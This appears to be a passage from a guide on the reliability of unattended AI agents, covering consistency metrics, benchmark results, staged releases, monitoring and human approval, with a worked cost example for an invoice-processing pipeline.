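| Requests with at least one success in five | 80% | 99.97% |
| Requests with five successes in five | 80% | 33% |

Researchers call the second measure pass@k and the third pass^k, where k is the number of runs. A high pass@k is useful if someone can pick out the right answer from several attempts. An unattended pipeline has to be right each time, so pass^k is the better measure for it. The predictable agent is also easier to manage, since its owner can learn which requests to send to a person.

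Rabanser and colleagues measure this with a score they call outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its runs on a task, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the overall score is the average over all tasks. With five runs, five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so a high score doesn't mean the agent is right.

Princeton's online dashboard has a separate page for each model. This table combines the pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which cover 26 customer-service tasks. The last column is calculated from the scores, which are consistent with three runs per task, although the paper describes five.

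| Model | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 20.5% | 0.761 | 7 of 26 |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 60.3% | 0.795 | 6 of 26 |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 79.5% | 0.829 | 5 of 26 |

Haiku was wrong most of the time but nearly as consistent as the newer models. The success rate rose by almost 60 percentage points from the oldest model to the newest, while the number of tasks with mixed results fell by only two, which could be chance. If there were three runs per task, GPT-5.5 got all three right on 18 or 19 of the 26 tasks, about 70%, which is below its average success rate of 79.5%.

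More open-ended work seems to be less predictable. On Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, a broader consistency score, which also covers the agent's choice of actions and use of resources, was 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA. These are only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, so a team still has to run its own cases several times.

An agent's stated confidence is a weak signal for deciding when a pipeline should send a case to a person. In a random pairing of one success and one failure by GPT-5.5 on the airline tasks, the success had the higher confidence about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A rule such as sending the case to a person when the amount doesn't match the order usually works better.

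### Thirty thousand clean runs

Suppose a company wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its pipeline fails on fewer than one invoice in 10,000. By the 3/n bound, this takes about 30,000 representative runs without a failure. If one run fails, the number needed rises to about 47,000. At 100 invoices a day, 30,000 runs take 300 working days, and the count starts again if the company switches models.

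Testing the parts separately is even slower. For a 20-step pipeline to stay below one undetected failure in 10,000 runs, each step must stay below about one in 200,000, which takes 600,000 clean runs per step to show. So the final test should run the whole pipeline. Replaying old records can provide thousands of runs in a few hours, but it won't include records from suppliers who sign up later.

Most teams therefore can't show beforehand that serious failures are this rare. They can limit the damage instead.

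A small release runs a new version on only a few real cases. If a change breaks one invoice in 20 and the team releases it to 60 invoices and checks them all, the team has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and on average only three invoices go wrong. Releasing the change to 2,000 invoices at once would put about 100 wrong entries in the accounts.

Delaying irreversible actions gives people time to stop them. The pipeline can hold payments until the next morning, or mark records as deleted for 30 days before it erases them.

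Monitoring should compare simple counts, such as how many invoices went in and how many came out, and raise an alarm if the pipeline doesn't run. Someone should also check a random sample of results that raised no alarm. A model can help with this, but Rabanser and colleagues point out that a monitoring agent has the same weaknesses as the agents it monitors.

A person should decide whether to run any step that is both costly and hard to undo. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision. However, someone who has approved 200 correct payments in a row may stop reading them. Asking for few decisions helps, as does showing the original invoice beside the proposed payment.

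### How much evidence to require

The evidence should depend on what happens if the result is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues recommend setting minimum scores before an agent moves from a trial to real use, but they don't say what the scores should be. The minimums in this table are judgment calls too:

| | Throwaway script | Internal tool | Payments or data deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| If it goes wrong | One person notices and runs it again | Colleagues lose time or rely on wrong figures | The company loses money or data, perhaps permanently |
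| Before the first real run | Try it on a copy and look at the output | Run tests from a clean copy, including a few cases and properties that a person chose | Do the same, plus held-out cases, a replay of representative records with a stated failure bound, an independent review and a tested undo |
| Release | All at once | One team first, with the old method still available | A trial run with no real effects, then a small share with a person approving each action |
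| While it runs | Nothing | An alarm if it stops, and an occasional sample | A read-back after every action, random audits, spending or deletion limits, and a stop on any mismatch |
| After a change | Look at the output again | Rerun all the tests | Repeat the replay and go back to a small release |

For the two right-hand columns, a tool that uses a model on every run also needs repeated runs of the same cases. A pipeline belongs in the column for its most dangerous step. If a report generator also deletes old files, the deletion step needs the evidence in the last column unless the team removes that step from the pipeline.

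### An invoice pipeline

Suppose a firm receives 2,000 invoices a month and a clerk spends six minutes on each. That takes 200 hours a month, which costs $8,000 at $40 an hour. All the figures in this example are invented, but a firm could measure its own.

In the new pipeline, a model reads each invoice, because every supplier uses a different layout. Everything after that is a fixed program. It flags the invoice for a person if any of these is true:

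- The line items and tax don't add up to the total.
- The amount or currency doesn't match the purchase order.
- The bank account differs from the one on file.
- The firm has already paid an invoice with that number.

The last three rules use information that didn't come from the model's reading of the invoice, so they are less likely to share its mistakes than a second model reading the same blurred scan.

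This pipeline belongs in the last column of the table because it makes payments. The firm tests the undo by cancelling a scheduled payment, and someone who didn't build the pipeline reviews the pipeline. The firm then runs it on 3,000 random invoices from last year. A script compares the results with the clerks' entries, and a person checks the original invoice wherever the two differ, since clerks make mistakes too. The model misread 60 of the invoices. The rules flagged 54 of those and missed the other six. They also flagged 90 invoices that the model had read correctly.

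So about 0.2% of invoices would go through with an undetected error, or four a month. With only six such errors in the sample, the 95% upper bound is about 0.4%, or eight a month. Both rates are far above one in 10,000, but the firm decides it can accept four to eight errors a month if they are small and recoverable. It therefore requires a person to approve payments over $5,000 and any new bank account. New accounts need approval however well the replay went, because a random sample of last year's invoices is little help in predicting what a fraudster will try next.

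The release has three stages. In the first month, clerks work as before while the pipeline writes its results to a file and pays nothing. In the second, it handles the 200 or so invoices under $500 from long-standing suppliers, and a person approves every payment. It then takes on the rest in steps, as long as the audits find no more errors than predicted from the replay. Each payment waits until the next morning, and a separate query then confirms that the bank has the right amount and account. The rules normally flag about five invoices in 100, so the pipeline stops if they flag 15.

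Once it is fully running, the people involved have this work each month:

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Resolve 96 flagged invoices, at 10 minutes each | 16 |
| Approve 100 large or unusual payments, at 3 minutes each | 5 |
| Audit 50 randomly chosen invoices that raised no flag, at 6 minutes each | 5 |
| Maintain the pipeline and retest it after changes | 10 |
| Total | 36 |

The firm saves 164 hours, worth $6,560. If an undetected error costs $150 on average, the four expected errors of this kind cost $600, leaving a net gain of about $5,960 before the model's fees. Without the flags, approvals and audits, the firm would save 190 hours, worth $7,600, but all 40 misread invoices would go through and cost $6,000. Checking takes 26 hours a month and raises the gain from $1,600 to $5,960.

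The audit is meant to reveal a large change in the rate of undetected errors, such as one caused by a new model version that misreads tax. If the rate jumps to 5%, a monthly sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one error. At the normal rate of 0.2%, the audit would find nothing in nine months out of ten, so it can't distinguish 0.2% from 0.4%.

With 100 invoices a month instead of 2,000, the clerk's work would take only 10 hours, the same as the upkeep. The firm would do better to keep the clerk, perhaps with a model to draft the entries.

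### When a quick look is enough

An extra check pays for itself if it costs less than the loss it prevents. For each item, that loss is

p × d × L,

where p is the chance of an error, d is the share of errors that the check catches and L is the cost of an error that gets through.

After the automatic rules run, an invoice has a 0.2% chance of an undetected error. If a person catches 90% of those, a three-minute check that costs $2 is worth it only if L is above about $1,100. For an ordinary invoice with an L of $150, the check prevents 27 cents of expected loss, so having someone approve every payment would waste money.

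The same reasoning favours very light checks for much of what people ask agents to write. If a script renames copies of 40 holiday photos, anyone can spot a mistake in the folder and run the script again. Testing it for an hour would take more time than the script saves. Demanding too much evidence can also do harm if people keep doing slow, error-prone manual work because the replacement never gets approved.

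A quick look is enough only when errors are easy to see and do little harm. A chart with a wrong total looks much like a correct one, and people may base a budget on it before anyone notices. A script can also need more checking when its use changes. If someone schedules the photo script to run every night on the company's only copy of its product pictures, it needs the evidence required for data deletion, even though its code hasn't changed.
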